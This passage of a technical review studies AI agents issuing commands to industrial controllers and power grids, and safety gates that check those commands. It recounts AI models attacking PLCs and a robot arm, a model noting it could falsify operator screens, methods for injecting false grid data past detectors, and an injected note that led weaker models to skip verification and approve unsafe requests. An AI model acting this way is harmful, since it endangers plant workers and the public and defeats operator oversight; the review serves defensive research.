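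| Simulated process | Attempts with an accepted write to the process | Attempts with a sustained harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 25 |
| Heater | 36 | 20 |
| Heated mixing tank | 34 | 19 |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 |
| All | 137 | 75 |

The two rates differ because acceptance takes only a moment and depends on the message and the device, while a physical effect depends on everything else acting on the process over the next half-minute or more. The PLC's control program may overwrite a value that an agent has just changed, or counteract its effect. The heater had a protective trip that forced cooling at 135°C, only five degrees above the temperature the agents had to maintain. In the mixing tank, recovery logic lowered the level again while the agent was trying to keep both the level and the temperature high. The four connected tanks were hardest because the goal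 required one tank to be nearly full and another about half full, and water let into one affects the others.

In 115 attempts, the process stayed in the warning region for at least five seconds, but in 40 of those it never met the full condition for 30 seconds.

This resistance came from ordinary feedback control and interlocks, none of which depended on the purpose of a command. The interlocks also left gaps. On the single tank, the recovery logic took over at 90%, but the study counted anything above 85% as harmful, so the interlock did not cover the range from 85% to 90%.

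The gap between the rate of accepted process writes and the rate of sustained effects is not a dependable safety margin either. GPT 5.5, the strongest of the five models, turned 38 of its 40 accepted writes into a sustained effect, while the other four together did so with 37 of 97. When Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study and let the agents see more of the process, the share of accepted writes that led to a sustained effect rose from 44% to 64%. Much of the gap therefore came from what the agents did not know or could not work out. An operator's assistant would normally see the plant's screens in full, and newer models are presumably better at this kind of control.

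The 55% figure would also be a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. The goals in PLCBench were extreme conditions that the control program was built to prevent. The program would not prevent an agent from lowering tank 2 when the operator meant tank 1, because lowering a tank to 60% is a normal operation. If the agent changes the setpoint, the control loop will bring the tank to the new level. An accepted but unintended setpoint would probably take effect nearly every time.

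Zhou and colleagues suggest that plants limit which values a session may change and reject writes that conflict with the operating mode or the current state of the process, but they did not test either measure. Both would improve the controller-side check on whether a write is admissible, though that check still would not use the operator's request.

### Booz Allen's factory

Tests that the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026 also used real machinery. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory. Its hundreds of devices included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robot arm. AI models met all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer edge to acting inside the control zone in just over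 16 minutes. In another test, a model took control of the robot arm and moved it.

Booz Allen set the objectives and built the environment. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly says that independent replication would be needed to know how widely the results apply. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report that calls the findings preliminary, says the company used two models from leading providers and withheld their names. Without the names, nobody can repeat the tests with the same models or say how newer ones compare. The eight-out-of-eight result also can't be compared with PLCBench's rate of accepted commands, because it counts objectives met, and a model could meet an objective after any number of refused commands.

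The test required the models to get human approval before they exploited a weakness or did anything with a physical effect, so a person who knew the objective approved the arm's movement before it happened. Nothing suggests that the arm's controller also required this approval, so the same command would presumably have worked without it.

One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and other network defences also slowed or blocked some actions, though the models often found another way. The rejected stop is hard to interpret because it hindered an attacker here but would also have hindered an operator's agent trying to stop a machine in an emergency.

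Equipment of this kind often has a switch with a "local" setting, which gives control to the person standing next to the machine and makes it ignore remote commands. Corna and Oliveira tested a similar rule on a substation device, which accepted or blocked commands based on where they came from. The switch also records one piece of intent that the controller can read, namely that nobody should start the motor remotely for now. This protects a technician working on the machine, but it would not stop an agent from starting the motor for a cancelled job once the switch is back on "remote".

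In the SCADA test, one gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC that the model had found. Those PLCs would have treated any command through the gateway as coming from an accepted sender, whoever was behind it. DNP3's designers ran into the same limit. The model wrote that it could send such commands and also "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review points out that the model inferred this capability, and that the tests did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator. If the screens could be falsified, an operator could not use them to check whether a command had gone as intended.

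### Agents that did as they were told

The attack studies provide little evidence about whether an operator's own agent would depart from its instructions. The agents in PLCBench and at Booz Allen had harmful goals, and when they succeeded, they did what they had been instructed to do. Only a plant operator would have considered their commands unintended, and neither test included an operator with a separate request. The Siemens experiment is better evidence because its agent was supposed to pursue the user's goal.

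The attack tests had a few unplanned effects. In Booz Allen's SCADA test, a model first edited the wrong version of the operator interface. The system accepted the edit, and the model looked for the mistake only after the displays did not change. That error was harmless and easy to correct. But when Forescout researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help extend an attack on a test PLC, the attempt permanently disabled the device. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the damage as accidental.

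## Transmission grid: trying a command on a network model before release

The what-if check on the water tank used one line of arithmetic, which its designers wanted to replace with a proper simulator. Operators of transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power over long distances, already use such simulators. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine in North American control rooms. Transmission operators must assess the grid's reliability at least every 30 minutes, and in practice do so about every five minutes. Experienced operators usually know which way a control action will push the grid, but in unusual conditions they need a numerical model to work out how far.

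*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It places a gate between the agent and the grid's control software. The gate tries each proposed command on a network model and releases it only if the predicted result stays within limits.

### How the gate decides

The agent can propose only four kinds of command. In the table, a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect, and a branch is a line or transformer between two buses.

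| Command | What the agent specifies | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch (change a generator's output) | Generator, megawatts | Generator and branch limits |
| Open a branch | Branch number | Whether the network still holds together, branch limits |
| Shed load (cut supply to customers) | Bus, fraction | Limits on total and critical load shed |
| Do nothing | Nothing | Whether the current state is within limits |

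The gate first checks that the command fits this vocabulary, names real equipment and has numbers in range. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and solves a DC power flow, a standard simplification that leaves out voltage levels, reactive power and losses. In this model, each bus has a voltage angle, and the power on a branch is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends:

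*p = AᵀBAθ*

*f = BAθ*

Here *p* is the net power entering the network at each bus, *θ* is the set of angles, and *f* is the flow on each branch. The matrix *A* shows which buses each branch connects, and *B* describes how readily each branch carries power. The gate calculates *p* from the generation and load after the command, solves the first equation for the angles, and puts them into the second to get the flows. One generator, called the slack generator, covers any difference between supply and demand.

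The predicted state *x* must then belong to a safe set:

*S = { x : C(x) = 1, |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ, p_min ≤ p_g ≤ p_max, L(x) ≤ L_max }*

*C(x)* = 1 means that the network is connected and the equations have a solution. The other conditions keep the flow on each branch *k* within its rating *Fₖ*, each generator's output *p_g* within its range, and the load shed *L(x)* within its limits. If *M(x, a)* is the state that the model predicts after command *a*, the release rule is:

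*G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and M(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0*

The gate releases a command only when *G* = 1. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits it would break, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the modelled grid outside *S*, under three assumptions: every command to the equipment goes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and the model exactly predicts the quantities that *S* uses. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in *S*. By the third assumption, the actual state matches the prediction, so it is also in *S*. The first two assumptions rule out commands that bypass the gate.

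The first two assumptions depend on wiring and permissions. The agent must have no credentials for the equipment, and the guarantee fails if it can open its own connection from an engineer's laptop. The third assumption is harder to meet, and a DC model cannot meet it exactly on a real grid, if only because real lines lose some power as heat.

### What zero unsafe releases out of 500 means

The test used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard network with 20 branches and five generators. According to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999), the system represents part of a Midwestern US grid as of February 1962 and has no line limits. Rafy therefore set each branch's limit at 35% above its normal flow, or at 25 MW if that was higher.

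A random program, not a language model, proposed one command in each of 1,000 trials, with slightly different loads each time. It was set to choose an unsafe command with probability 0.84 in the 500 "attacked" trials and 0.06 in the 500 ordinary trials. It drew the unsafe commands from the eight worst available. Rafy then ran the same proposals through four policies.

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released in 500 ordinary trials |
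|---|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 421 | 40 |
| Schema validation (types and ranges) | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

Schema validation stopped nothing because every proposal was well formed by design. The text filter, which looked for visible signs of an injected instruction, caught blunt overrides and false claims of authority but missed disguised instructions and ones planted in a retrieved procedure. It also missed all 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, which contained no hostile text. (The study reports only overall rates, and the ordinary-trial counts are calculated from them.) A gate that examines a command's effect has an advantage because its check does not depend on whether an attack or a mistake produced the command.

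The gate released no unsafe commands, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Rafy labelled commands unsafe using the same DC model, ratings and limits that the gate used to decide which to release. The gate therefore had to refuse every command labelled unsafe, unless the code had a bug. The 95% confidence interval, 0 to 0.76%, allows for the limited number of trials but not for any error in the model. Rafy describes the result as a check that the program follows its own rule.

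The 421 reflects the probability that Rafy chose for the 500 draws, not the behaviour of an AI, and a setting of 0.2 would have produced about 100. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, measured the behaviour of five fairly small language models as they restored power after faults on simulated distribution feeders, the local lines that supply customers. The models made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per episode. This rate can't be compared with Rafy's 84%, because an episode allows up to 20 tool calls and nobody was attacking the models, but it does show that real models propose unsafe switching without being tricked into it. Of 15,706 actions that the guard in FLARE rejected, 96.4% would have broken a physical limit. No unsafe action reached the simulated grid, which Subrahmanyam and Choudhary credit to the guard rather than to the models.

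### When the model's numbers are wrong

The more useful part of Rafy's study drops the third assumption. It kept the gate's original model but used a second copy of the grid, with altered loads or ratings, to determine which commands were actually unsafe. The percentages below show how many of those unsafe commands the gate released.

| Size of error | Loads off by up to this much, either way | True branch ratings lower by this much |
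|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong line ratings do more damage than wrong loads because the rating errors all go in the same direction. If the model rates a line at 100 MW but it can carry only 80 MW, the gate will release any command that puts 90 MW on it. Random errors in the loads partly cancel out along a line, though false measurements chosen by an attacker may not.

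These rates depend on which commands the agent proposes, because an error of this kind matters only for commands that bring the grid close to a limit. A different agent could therefore do better or worse with the same faulty model.

The gate refused no safe commands in any of these tests. When the model's ratings were overstated, it could not have refused one, because a flow within the true limit is always within the model's higher limit. An operator could protect against such errors by having the gate use, for example, 80% of each rating, but the gate would then sometimes block a safe command.

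Faulty model parameters have already contributed to a large blackout that involved no AI. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) describes how the utility PacifiCorp took a 500 kV line out of service for planned work in November 2025. Its analysis software reported no violations, but incorrect parameters were masking the results and some alarms had never been enabled. The work had also been delayed from 8 a.m. until after noon, and wind generation had risen in the meantime. When the line opened, power shifted to a neighbouring line, the local voltage collapsed, and protective equipment disconnected the second line within 0.4 seconds. The blackout affected about 250,000 customers.

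The operators had intended to open that line, so comparing the command with their request would not have revealed a problem. A TwinGridShield gate couldn't have predicted the voltage collapse either, even with correct parameters, because a DC model leaves out voltage levels.

### A grid that is already overloaded

Rafy's release rule blocks useful partial fixes when a branch is overloaded before the agent acts. A command that relieves half the overload still leaves the grid outside *S*, so the gate rejects it and passes only a command that brings the grid into *S* in one step.

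Zhou, Jiang and colleagues studied this situation on a simulated distribution network in *SiLR* (September 2026). They chose 24 scenarios in which repairing the grid takes several actions, and ran each five times with the language model Qwen3-14B. With a gate that accepted only a fully repaired grid, the agent did not repair the grid in any of the 120 runs.

One remedy is to add up all the overloads and accept any command that doesn't make the total noticeably worse. The best version of this gate recovered in 96 runs, but the total can fall even when a command makes one branch dangerously worse. For example, if a command changes the overloads on two branches from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but the overload on one branch nearly doubles.

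SiLR instead checks each branch separately. It accepts a command if no new branch becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. The agent recovered in all 120 runs with this gate. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also prove that no single score can replace this branch-by-branch comparison. For example, one state might have a large overload on branch A, and another might have smaller overloads on both A and B. Moving from the first to the second overloads B, and moving back makes the overload on A worse, so a sound gate should refuse both moves. But any single score rates one state at least as good as the other, so a gate that relies on it will allow at least one of the moves.

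They then listed every unsafe single action in two sets of simulated states and counted how many each gate would admit. The first set involved only branch overloads, and the second also involved voltage limits.

| The gate admits an action if | Of 558 unsafe actions | Of 42,410 unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| The total violation does not grow | 108 | 17,200 |
| The worst violation does not grow | 46 | 17,663 |
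| The number of violations, then their total, does not grow | 88 | 22,729 |
| No new violation appears | 258 | 26,817 |
| No new violation appears and no existing one gets worse (SiLR) | 0 | 0 |

Listing every action avoids the biggest weakness of Rafy's main experiment, because the counts don't depend on how often somebody decided that an agent should misbehave. The 26,817 actions are 63.2% of a list of only unsafe actions, and neither figure is an attack rate, because an agent might propose these actions often or never.

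SiLR's own zeros have much the same limitation as TwinGridShield's. The gate tries each action on an exact copy of the simulator, so its prediction is always right, and "unsafe" appears to mean roughly what the gate forbids. The other rows are more informative because they cover rules that an engineer might reasonably have chosen. When both kinds of limit applied, each rule admitted at least 40% of the unsafe actions.

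One attack in the study told the agent to stall by making tiny adjustments that broke no rule and never fixed anything. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the grid ends up worse than it would have without intervention, or if the system reports a recovery that hasn't happened. Stalling did not succeed by that standard, but an operator who had asked the agent to clear an overload would presumably say it did, because the agent would not have done what was asked.

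### Opening the wrong line within every limit

Besides stalling, an agent can pass such a gate by proposing a different action from the one the operator asked for. Suppose an operator of the 14-bus grid wants line 9–14, which connects buses 9 and 14, out of service so that a crew can work on it, but the agent proposes opening line 13–14 instead.

PSCAD's *IEEE 14 Bus System* (2018) gives the normal flows. Customers at bus 14 use 14.9 MW, of which 9.3 MW arrives over line 9–14 and 5.6 MW over line 13–14, the only two lines to the bus. TwinGridShield would handle the proposal as follows.

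1. Line 13–14 exists, so the command is well formed.
2. Bus 14 is still connected through line 9–14, so the network holds together.
3. Line 9–14 now carries all 14.9 MW, well under its assigned rating of 25 MW.
4. No other branch gains more than the 5.6 MW that has to find a new route, and Rafy's formula for the ratings leaves every branch at least 6.4 MW to spare at normal load.
5. Generation and load have not changed, so the remaining limits hold.

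The gate releases the command. The line the crew is about to work on is still live and carries 60% more power than before. Crews normally test a line before touching it, which may well save them here, but the gate does nothing to protect them.

The command the operator asked for is the riskier of the two by the gate's standard. With line 9–14 open, bus 14 draws all its power through bus 13, and the DC equations give a flow of about 24.7 MW on line 6–13, which is rated at 25 MW. If load across the grid were 2% higher, the gate would refuse that command and release the wrong one.

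The mistake is also hard to correct. If the operator notices it and repeats the request to open line 9–14, the gate would rightly block the command, because with line 13–14 already open, it would disconnect bus 14 entirely. A person would first have to close line 13–14, since the prototype has no command for closing a branch.

A better network model would not enable the gate to check a command against the operator's request, because the gate never receives the request. In Rafy's description of the control loop, the request goes to the agent, while the gate's function *G(x, a)* takes only the state of the grid and the proposed command. The gate therefore gives the same verdict on opening line 13–14 whether the operator asked to open that line, asked to open another, or made no request. Rafy says that a monitor of this kind does not "determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate",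 and it also doesn't determine whether the command serves that objective.

An agent could pick the wrong line because it is mistaken about the network's layout. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) asked ten language models 40 questions about how power networks are connected, without giving them any tools. GPT-5.4 did best with 70% correct, and the average was 30%. GPT-5.4 answered significantly better when given verified network data. The questions did not involve issuing commands, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would pick the wrong line, but they are a good reason not to let an agent work from memory. Even correct network data would not show which line the operator meant, because 9–14 and 13–14 are both real lines into bus 14.

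According to Anderson and colleagues, control room operators coordinate most control actions with field crews and other control centres by three-way communication, a form of read-back. TwinGridShield automates the model study but has no equivalent of read-back.

The gate logs each decision with the command, the verdict, the reason and a fingerprint of the grid's state. Each entry also contains a code computed from the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. In this example, the log would record that the gate approved opening line 13–14, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere to learn that the operator had asked for 9–14.

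## Distribution grid: when the agent and its checker share the same false data

Rafy tested TwinGridShield with random errors in the loads, but not with false readings chosen by an attacker. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) tests a gate of this kind with such readings. This is a different Xia from the one behind the Stuttgart experiments. The setting is a distribution grid, the local network between substations and customers, with many solar systems attached.

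Solar systems raise the voltage on the line they feed. When the sun is strong and demand is low, an operator may cap their output, then lift the caps once the grid can take more power. In the study, an agent handles requests to lift the caps for a group of solar systems. A request is safe if every voltage on the grid afterwards is within 5% of its nominal value. Voltages below are given as fractions of nominal, so the upper limit is 1.05.

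### How a control centre works out the state of a grid

No grid has a meter at every point, and the meters it does have disagree slightly. Control centres therefore use state estimation, which looks for the set of voltages that best fits all the readings together. The usual method, weighted least squares, picks the state *x* that minimises

*J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²*

Here *zᵢ* is a meter's reading, *hᵢ(x)* is what that meter should show if the grid were in state *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error. The residual is *zᵢ* − *hᵢ(x)*. Accurate meters have a small *σᵢ*, so their readings count for more.

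Suppose two meters on one line, each accurate to about 2 MW, read 100 and 104 MW. The best estimate is 102, each reading misses it by 2, and *J* is 2. With two readings and one unknown, ordinary meter noise pushes *J* above 6.6 only 1% of the time. If the second meter sticks at 120, the estimate becomes 110 and *J* rises to 50, so the software raises an alarm. Comparing *J* with a threshold in this way is called the chi-square test, and it is the standard form of bad-data detection. A second common test examines the largest residual after scaling each one by its normal size.

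Both tests look for readings that contradict each other. If an attacker raises both meters by 20, they read 120 and 124, the estimate is 122, and *J* is still 2. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a whole network. In a linear model the readings are *z = Hx + e*, where *H* describes the network and *e* is the noise. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The residual is then

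*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

which is exactly what it was before the attack. On a standard network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate.

Liu and colleagues noted that the attacker needs to know the network's configuration, which is hard to get. That requirement now looks weaker. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) built false readings for full AC models from past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the details of the particular network. They also say residual tests are still the main detection method in practice.

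### Why solar readings can move the estimate unnoticed

Transmission grids have spare meters, so an attacker has to falsify several readings consistently to go unnoticed. Distribution grids have few spare meters. *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (Dehghanpour, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators fill the gaps with "pseudo-measurements", such as load estimates based on past consumption. These estimates are rough, so they rarely expose a false reading.

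If the line in the example had only one meter, the estimate would always equal that meter's reading, so the residual would always be zero. Engineers call such a reading critical. In *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*, Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) say that a well-designed measurement system should have no critical readings, because bad-data detection cannot find errors in them.

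A reading can also be nearly critical. Suppose the second source on the line is a load forecast, accurate only to about 20 MW, and both sources read 100 MW. An attacker raises the meter reading to 120 MW. Because the meter has a hundred times the forecast's weight, the estimate rises to 119.8 MW and *J* rises to only about 1. The estimate absorbs 99% of the false increase, leaving 1% as the meter's residual.

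Those proportions are typical of solar telemetry, the output and voltage readings that solar systems report. In Xia's estimator, the median share of a change that showed up in the residual was 1.0% for active power readings and 2.4% for reactive power readings.

These readings are also exposed to attack because inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, commonly send their data over the internet to the manufacturer's cloud service, according to Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025). Many large solar farms report to a utility's control centre instead. *SUN:DOWN* reports 46 new vulnerabilities in the products and cloud services of three manufacturers, some of which would let an attacker take over devices.

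Such weaknesses don't show that anyone has falsified solar readings to mislead a grid operator. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the intruders in the December 2025 attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms wrecked the controllers that reported to the distribution operators. The operators lost contact with the farms, which is easier to notice than false readings.

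### What shared-evidence failure means

The agent reads the state estimate and uses a network model to predict what a command would do. An ordinary gate does the same, using the same estimate and a model built from the same records. Xia defines a *shared-evidence failure* as a case in which those readings or records are corrupted, the gate relies on them to approve a request, and the true voltages after the action break the limits.

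When the agent and the gate rely on the same false data, they will agree whatever the grid's true state is, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the data is correct.

The definition covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. For example, a technician may record a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the three conductors that carry power along a line), so the network model adds the installation's output to the wrong conductor. Neither the agent nor the gate can determine from the record whether the error was deliberate.

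Replacing the gate with a second AI might not help. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), a study of computer networks, reports that two verifier agents built on different language models both missed planted defects that explicit rules caught.

### The evidence-independent gate

Xia's gate keeps the ordinary check and adds voltage readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the utility by another channel. For each of four check points *j*, it requires

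*yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ*

where *yⱼ* is the smart-meter voltage now, *Δv̂ⱼ* is the rise that the network model predicts, *V_max* is the limit of 1.05, and *τ* is an optional tolerance, zero in the main tests.

Suppose the true voltage at a house is 1.042 and the request would raise it by 0.013, to an unsafe 1.055. False solar readings have lowered the estimate to 1.034, so the ordinary gate calculates 1.034 + 0.013 = 1.047 and approves the request. The independent gate uses the smart meter's reading of 1.041, which is slightly low, calculates 1.041 + 0.013 = 1.054, and rejects the request.

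If a command passes the check at a given point, the true voltage there can exceed the limit by at most the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise (plus *τ*, if there is one). The false solar readings do not affect this bound as long as they cannot affect the predicted rise, an assumption that later caused trouble.

The guarantee covers only points with a check, so the choice of points matters. The gate picks the points where the command itself would raise the voltage most. Picking those with the highest predicted voltage would let an attacker remove the worst point from the list by lowering its estimate. When Xia ranked by predicted voltage, the share of unsafe requests approved under attack rose from 3.2% to 15%.

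The last addition is a small trial step. The gate carries out half of the request, or a quarter if half looks risky, and compares the rise at the meters with the predicted rise. A meter that always reads 0.3% high does so before and after the step, so that error cancels. The trial is meant to catch wrong records, such as a solar system listed under the wrong phase, which would make the prediction wrong.

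If any check fails, the gate blocks the request and passes it to a human operator. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so the gate suits a planned release of solar power much better than an emergency.

### How the test keeps the truth hidden

The test used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local network, with 26 added solar systems that could produce 8.13 MW in total. One simulation represented the real grid. A separate model, built from the operator's records, supplied the estimate and the predictions. The only data the gates and agents received from the first simulation were meter readings, some of them falsified. Xia used that simulation's true state to set up the requests and score the decisions. This fixes the main weakness of the TwinGridShield experiment, which used the same model to make and score the decisions.

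In each of 1,654 cases, two to five solar systems sent requests to lift their caps. Xia sized the requests so that the highest true voltage would be between 1.0505 and 1.065 for unsafe requests and between 1.04 and 1.0495 for safe ones. All the safe requests were within about 1% of the limit, which makes the test much harder than ordinary grid operation.

The main attacker controlled all the solar telemetry and knew the operator's model and readings, but could not alter the smart meters or the utility's sensors. For each request, the attacker looked for false readings that would bring the predicted voltage under the limit with the least effect on the residuals. In the median case, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was 0.53%, and the chi-square statistic rose by 0.9, compared with the rise of about 30 needed to set off the alarm.

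| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Fresh readings from the solar channel, used in the inequality | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used in the inequality | 3.2% | 21% |
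| The same, with the trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The 95% is a share of 147 unsafe requests, all close to the limit and tested with a very well-informed attacker, so it doesn't predict the rate on a working grid. But without the attack, the same gate would have rejected nearly all of them. A larger margin is a poor remedy because the attacker can adjust the false data to allow for it.

Querying the solar systems again failed because the attacker also controls the second answer. Comparing the smart meters with the estimate did so badly because the attacker needs to shift the estimate at only a few points, and by little enough that the gap could pass for ordinary meter error. The inequality avoids this problem because it does not use the estimated voltage.

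The gate also rejected 22% of safe requests because of meter error. If the true voltage is 1.040 and the command adds 0.008, the result is a safe 1.048, but with a meter that reads 0.3% high, the calculated result is 1.051. With the inequality alone, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility whose requests rarely come close to the limit would therefore see few of these rejections. Better meters would also help. Reducing their fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the rejections from 36% to 9%.

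### Where the extra readings go

A utility with four trustworthy readings might reasonably feed them into its state estimator and let the mathematics sort out the conflict. Since a stricter gate always looks safer, Xia compared the two uses at the same strictness. Each gate was set to reject 10% of safe requests on one half of the cases and then scored on the other half. The estimator with smart-meter readings approved 32% of the unsafe requests under attack, while the inequality approved 8%. (On the second half, all the gates rejected more safe requests than planned, 15% to 18%.)

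The estimator did worse because its estimate is a compromise between all the readings. Many false readings had a stated accuracy similar to that of the four true ones, so the true ones moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth.

An estimator that gave all solar readings very little weight nearly matched the inequality, at 10%. It is a reasonable alternative, but it requires the utility to decide in advance which channel to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the solar systems that made the request, this estimator beat the inequality by about eight percentage points, because enough correct readings remained to outweigh the false ones.

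### Attacks adapted to the gate

Those attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate's rules and a choice of 18 kinds of false data, and found a weakness in the predicted rise.

The network model calculated the rise by adding the request to the solar system's reported output, capped at the system's maximum. For example, suppose a 100 kW system is producing 20 kW and requests 60 kW more. If it falsely reports 70 kW, the model predicts an increase of only 30 kW, so the predicted rise is half the true one and the gate may approve the request. The trial step doesn't expose the false report, because half the request is 30 kW, which still fits under the maximum, so the prediction for the trial is correct. Attacks of this kind got 87% of unsafe requests past the independent gate and 98% past the estimator with smart-meter readings.

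The repair started the calculation from the cap the operator had last commanded instead of the output the system reported. The operator's software already holds that number, and false telemetry cannot change it. On 300 new cases, the strongest adapted attack then got 20% of unsafe requests past the independent gate, compared with 78% past the estimator with smart-meter readings and 36% past the estimator that gave solar readings little weight.

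The independent gate still performs much better, but the 20% of unsafe requests that got through is far above 3.1%, and it may not be the worst case. The attacker searched a fixed list, and an attack outside that list might get more through. Even the attack designed for the ordinary gate got 11% of the unsafe requests through on these cases. Adapting the attack to the independent gate added the other nine percentage points. The adapted attack changed the predicted rise through nonlinear effects in the network model, such as the voltage levels at which an inverter's automatic voltage control changes its response. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of these attacks would move the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that limit.

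Wrong records were also harder to handle than false readings. When a solar system was recorded on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate 12%. The smart meters are not really independent in this case, because each meter's phase also comes from the utility's records.

Whether the separate channel is really separate depends on how the utility has built its network. CERT Polska (2026) reported in August that it had found a new route of attack involving a private APN, a closed section of a mobile network, while investigating a second heat and power plant attacked in the same December campaign. If a utility carried both its smart-meter and solar data over one such network, the two sources would be less independent than they appear on its network diagrams.

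### Claude models that checked without being told to

None of these results depends on who proposes the command. To test language models, Xia had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on requests. They had tools for running the state estimation, predicting the effect of a request, reading smart meters and applying a trial step. Each tool result was labeled with the source of its data. The models could approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or refer it to a person.

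The models avoided the ordinary gate's failure, although Xia expected them to repeat it because they received the same false estimate. With no gate and no instruction to verify anything, they read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, found voltages above the estimate, and cut back, rejected or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests under attack ended in a violation, while a simple script that relied on the estimate carried out all of them.

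This is encouraging, but the models were given a labeled, independent source of data. An agent with only the usual estimate and network model would have had nothing to compare them against. The models were also too cautious in safe cases with no attack, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested, while the trusting script behind the independent gate released 96%.

The models' habit of checking was fairly easy to break. In some episodes the data included a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar systems, saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a single meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems and none where the voltage would rise most. Opus ignored the note. This is the same weakness that let a work order start a pump, except that the note waived a check instead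 of requesting a command.

A wrong phase label led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. Writing the gate's rules into the prompt changed these counts to one, four and two, differences small enough to be chance. When Xia applied the real gate to the decisions the models had made without those rules, it blocked seven of the eight violations caused by the note and the phase labels.

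### Why making the gate mandatory changed so little

In the last experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent gate as a tool. If the gate approved a set of caps, it issued a token for exactly those caps. In the voluntary version the grid carried out whatever the model submitted, and in the mandatory version it carried out only approvals with a matching token. The attack cases included the note that discouraged checking.

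| Model | Episodes that used the gate when voluntary | Violations in 164 unsafe requests, voluntary | Violations in 164 unsafe requests, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet | 100% | 11 | 14 |

The small increases could be chance. Requiring the gate could have little effect because the models already used it almost every time, and the few approvals they made without a token happened to cause no harm. All but one of the models' violations came from commands that the gate had approved; the exception was a trial step that itself went slightly over the limit. Nearly all involved wrong phase labels, usually after a trial of only a quarter of the request, which produced a rise too small to distinguish from meter noise. The gate verified 44 of 135 unsafe proposals after a quarter step and one of 119 after a half step.

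Enforcement still matters because it guards against an agent that skips the check. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the mandatory one, where it could not release anything. The two models rarely skipped the check once it was a single convenient tool, but a different model or a more persuasive note might lead to many more skipped checks. The mandatory version reduced safe release by only two to five percentage points.

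### An operator who sees the same false picture

Like TwinGridShield, Xia's gate never receives the operator's request, so it would approve lifting the caps on the wrong group of solar systems if the voltages stayed acceptable. False data can also mislead the operator whose intent the command is supposed to match.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to "release the solar if there is room". The screen shows a predicted voltage of 1.047, so the agent lifts the caps. Checking this action against the request reveals no problem. If the agent asks for confirmation, the operator sees the same 1.047 and approves. The true voltage then rises to 1.055. The operator has approved an action whose effect they did not want, because the request depended on there being room.

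This makes the command unintended, as with the cancelled maintenance job, where an assumption had also stopped being true. Writing down the condition "there is room" would help only if the gate tested it with readings that the operator's screen does not depend on, because the condition would pass a test against the state estimate.

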